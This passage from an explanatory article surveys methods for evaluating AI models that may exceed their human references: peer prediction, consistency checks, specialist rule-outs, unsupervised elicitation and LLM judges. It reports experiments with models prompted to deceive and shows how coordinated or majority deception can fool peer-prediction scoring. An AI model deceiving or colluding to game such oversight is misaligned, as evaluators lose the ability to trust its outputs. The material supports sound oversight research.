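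A source doesn't need to agree with the target to earn credit. Qiu and colleagues argue that a model that solves a tricky problem can often identify where others will go wrong, so its answer can help predict their mistakes. Whether it does depends on the predictor. Suppose one model correctly answers B to a question with four options, and three others wrongly answer C. A crude predictor starts at 25% for each option, then gives 60% to whichever answer it reads and splits the rest evenly. Each C model scores about 1.1 and the B model scores −1.9, so the only correct model comes last. A predictor that identified C as the usual mistake might raise its estimate of C after reading a good explanation of B, and the correct model would then earn credit.

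### What the theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this scoring. Each participant has a private answer, which it can report or replace with a different one. If all participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how the private answers are related, nobody can expect to gain by being the only dishonest one. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average score.

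Models trained on different data won't share all their beliefs, so a further theorem relaxes the assumption that they do. Under this theorem, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if beliefs differ only within limits and all come from the same distribution, and if there are enough participants and predictors.

Honesty in these theorems means reporting what the model believes, so a model that reports a false belief it holds still counts as honest. The theorems also don't rule out coordinated deception. If every participant swapped yes and no, and the predictor knew it, the answers would predict one another as well as before and the scores would stay the same. The theorems apply to models trying to maximise this score, so experiments are needed to find out whether the method works on ordinary models.

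### Small predictors and large deceptive models

In the main test, the participants were copies of a single model with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters. Some copies were prompted to answer honestly and others to deceive. The predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores separated honest from deceptive participants, and compared this with LLM judges that graded the answers directly.

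The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally improved as the size gap widened, and it worked well even when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Qiu and colleagues explain that a predictor learns little from the source if it can solve the question alone, but otherwise has to rely on the source, so honest answers help it more and deceptive ones hurt it more. The trend also held in a test with six participants from three model families, half of them deceptive.

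The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, appeared only in a test without deception. That test used a 7-billion-parameter predictor and 37,079 questions, and Llama models with 405, 70 and 8 billion parameters tended to rank in that order.

Size alone doesn't explain the results. In another comparison, a 360-million-parameter predictor gave the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter predictor did just as well with a participant about a fifth of its size. But a 3-billion-parameter predictor paired with a 7-billion-parameter participant did so on only 44% of questions, worse than guessing.

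Detecting deception is also easier than detecting error. The table shows the correlation between scores and answer correctness for participating models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
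| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations are low, partly because a continuous score can't correlate perfectly with a right-or-wrong mark. The negative values are the bigger problem, because they mean correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a predictor by testing candidates on questions with known answers. An evaluator therefore still needs some ground truth, and a predictor that works on those questions may not work on harder ones.

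The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in maths, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy.

The method can also fail when deceptive models aren't a minority. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. A 360-million-parameter predictor did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Honest models that all learned the same falsehood could cause the same failure.

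### Contradictions

An evaluator can also look for contradictions between a single model's answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses rules that the correct answers must obey, whatever those answers are. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the model gives 40% instead, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

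Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine far stronger than any human, rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When a position has no pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. In a test of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

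The size of a contradiction puts a lower limit on the error. If two ratings of the same position differ by 0.5, at least one of them is wrong by 0.25 or more. Suppose a model gives opposite answers to two equivalent wordings of a yes/no question 16% of the time. Exactly one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so the model's accuracy can't be above 92%. It could be far lower, because the model may give the same wrong answer to both wordings in the other 84% of cases, so consistency doesn't show that a model is accurate.

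Contradictions also become harder to find as models improve. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did.

These checks can work even where people disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, and in 78 cases it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

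Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They treat forecasts as betting prices and calculate the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting the contradictions. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

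The profit is zero when p and q add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, and forecasts of 89% and 1% give 0.057. Both pairs add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but the same gap gives a larger profit when forecasts are near 0% or 100%.

Averaged over ten kinds of check, this profit correlated with forecasters' Brier scores at 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions based on news articles. A second measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, although that test involves no forecasting.

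Some checks are much more informative than others. The best compares P(A) × P(B given A) with P(A and B), and its profit correlated with Brier scores at 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A forecaster that knows nothing and always answers 50% passes the check on opposites but fails the better one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

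Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction. The adjusted forecasts had fewer contradictions of that kind, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. A developer who used consistency as a training reward might get a model that had only learned to avoid contradicting itself.

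### Specialists who can only rule options out

A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses judgements like this to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions whose options each come from a different field.

For each question, the evaluator asks one of the K specialists, picked at random, about the option in their field, and a "no" rules it out. Let A be the model's accuracy, and r the rate at which it picks the ruled-out option. It can do this only when it is wrong, which has probability 1 − A. If the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, it is the one the model picked with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

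r = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which gives A = 1 − (K − 1) × r.

If there are four options and the model picks a ruled-out option 5% of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%.

Choosing the specialist at random makes the ruled-out option equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and otherwise always picks the most plausible wrong option. A randomly chosen specialist rules out that option a third of the time, so r is 10% and the formula correctly gives 70%. If the evaluator asked only about the other two wrong options, the model would never pick a ruled-out one, and the formula would give 100%.

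A "no" carries less information than a correct answer, so the evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many of them for the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is 3.4 times as many for a model with 85% accuracy and four options, and 71 times as many for a model with 20% accuracy and 16 options, roughly as in one of the paper's tests on financial reports.

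The paper's experiments generated the specialists' replies from existing answer keys. The results support the mathematics but don't show how often real specialists rule out the right answer. If specialists did so 10% of the time when the answer was in their own field, a model that is 85% accurate would appear to be 77% accurate. The method therefore penalises a model for knowing a field better than its specialist does.

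### Labels without any human judgement

Unsupervised elicitation tries to get labels out of a model using only what the model already knows. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a set of labels that fit together well. They score each possible set by

α × predictability − contradictions.

Predictability is high if the model can guess each label from all the others. Contradictions are pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as "correct" for two different answers to the same maths problem. Without the contradiction term, labelling everything "correct" could get a high score, because each label would be easy to guess from the rest. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

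The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the most likely label under the model, given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally some that lower it, which helps it escape a bad start. Finally, the model trains on these labels.

| Task | Accuracy after training on the model's own labels | After training on supplied labels |
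|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% (from human annotators) |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The blog test is the most relevant to models that surpass their references. Five people who tried the task on 100 pairs of posts were right 60% of the time, but the bloggers had reported their own gender, so the correct answers were known. If the answer key had come from those five people and its errors were independent of the model's, a model that was right 80% of the time would have scored 56%. Researchers can test any method for unanswerable questions this way, by choosing a task that people do badly and withholding the known answers until the end.

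Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Another model graded both assistants, so this is weaker evidence than the blog result.

The method can only find concepts that are already natural to the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, the model's labels were no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly proves that this kind of self-improvement works when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data.

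A dataset may also contain a pattern that the model picks up more readily than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including one similar to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute. When the task was to judge whether statements by politicians and other public statements were true, all but one kind of method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On maths problems, adding a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions cut most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

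The unsupervised methods also did poorly at telling harmless computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the training examples were harmless. They were about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths. Combining several methods helped only in some cases. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed when there is no ground truth to show that the labels tracked the wrong thing.

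### When models make the same mistakes

Methods that treat agreement as evidence work best when models make different mistakes. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and erred independently, their majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tried a vote of 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

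Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity between models by

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Two independent models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities each model gives to the options, so it also captures differences in confidence.

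Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This weakens peer prediction and voting just as the models become harder for people to check. The similarity also affects majority-vote rewards and latent class analysis.

LLM judges have the same problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' free-text answers without a key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

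Agreement among models can also mean that the key is wrong. In a small comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found science questions that every model got wrong according to the key, including one where the key was B and all of them answered D. The models may share a misconception or the question may be faulty, and counting votes can't show which.

### Why a judge can save at most half the labels

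An evaluator with a limited number of ground-truth labels can have an LLM judge grade a very large number of answers, then use the labels to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its average. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that this can at most halve the number of labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, as is the case when that model is the strongest available.

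Suppose a model and a judge are each wrong on 10% of yes/no questions, and never on the same ones, which is the best case for the evaluator. The judge rejects any answer that differs from its own, so it rejects 20% of the model's answers, and half of those rejections are mistakes. The evaluator needs labels to find out what share of the rejections are justified, and a share near one half is the hardest to estimate precisely.

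With n randomly chosen labels, about 0.2n fall on rejected answers. The variance of the estimated error rate is then 0.2² × 0.25 / 0.2n, or 0.05/n. Without the judge, it would be 0.1 × 0.9 / n, or 0.09/n. The judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed to 0.05/0.09, or 56%. If the model and the judge both have an error rate of e, the figure is

1 / (2(1 − e)),

which approaches one half as e gets smaller but never falls below it.

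Shared mistakes reduce the saving. The table keeps both error rates at 10%.

| Share of the model's errors that the judge also makes | Labels needed, compared with using no judge |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| 10% (independent errors) | 61% |
| 50% | 80% |
| All | 100% |

In the last row, the judge accepts every answer, so its verdicts are useless.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the accuracy estimate, much like the correction for a faulty answer key. But those rates are hard to estimate well when the model being evaluated may be better than the judge.

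The calculation above assumes that the labelled questions are a random sample. Checking only the answers the judge rejects would require fewer labels but, as in the exam audits, would miss any shared mistakes.
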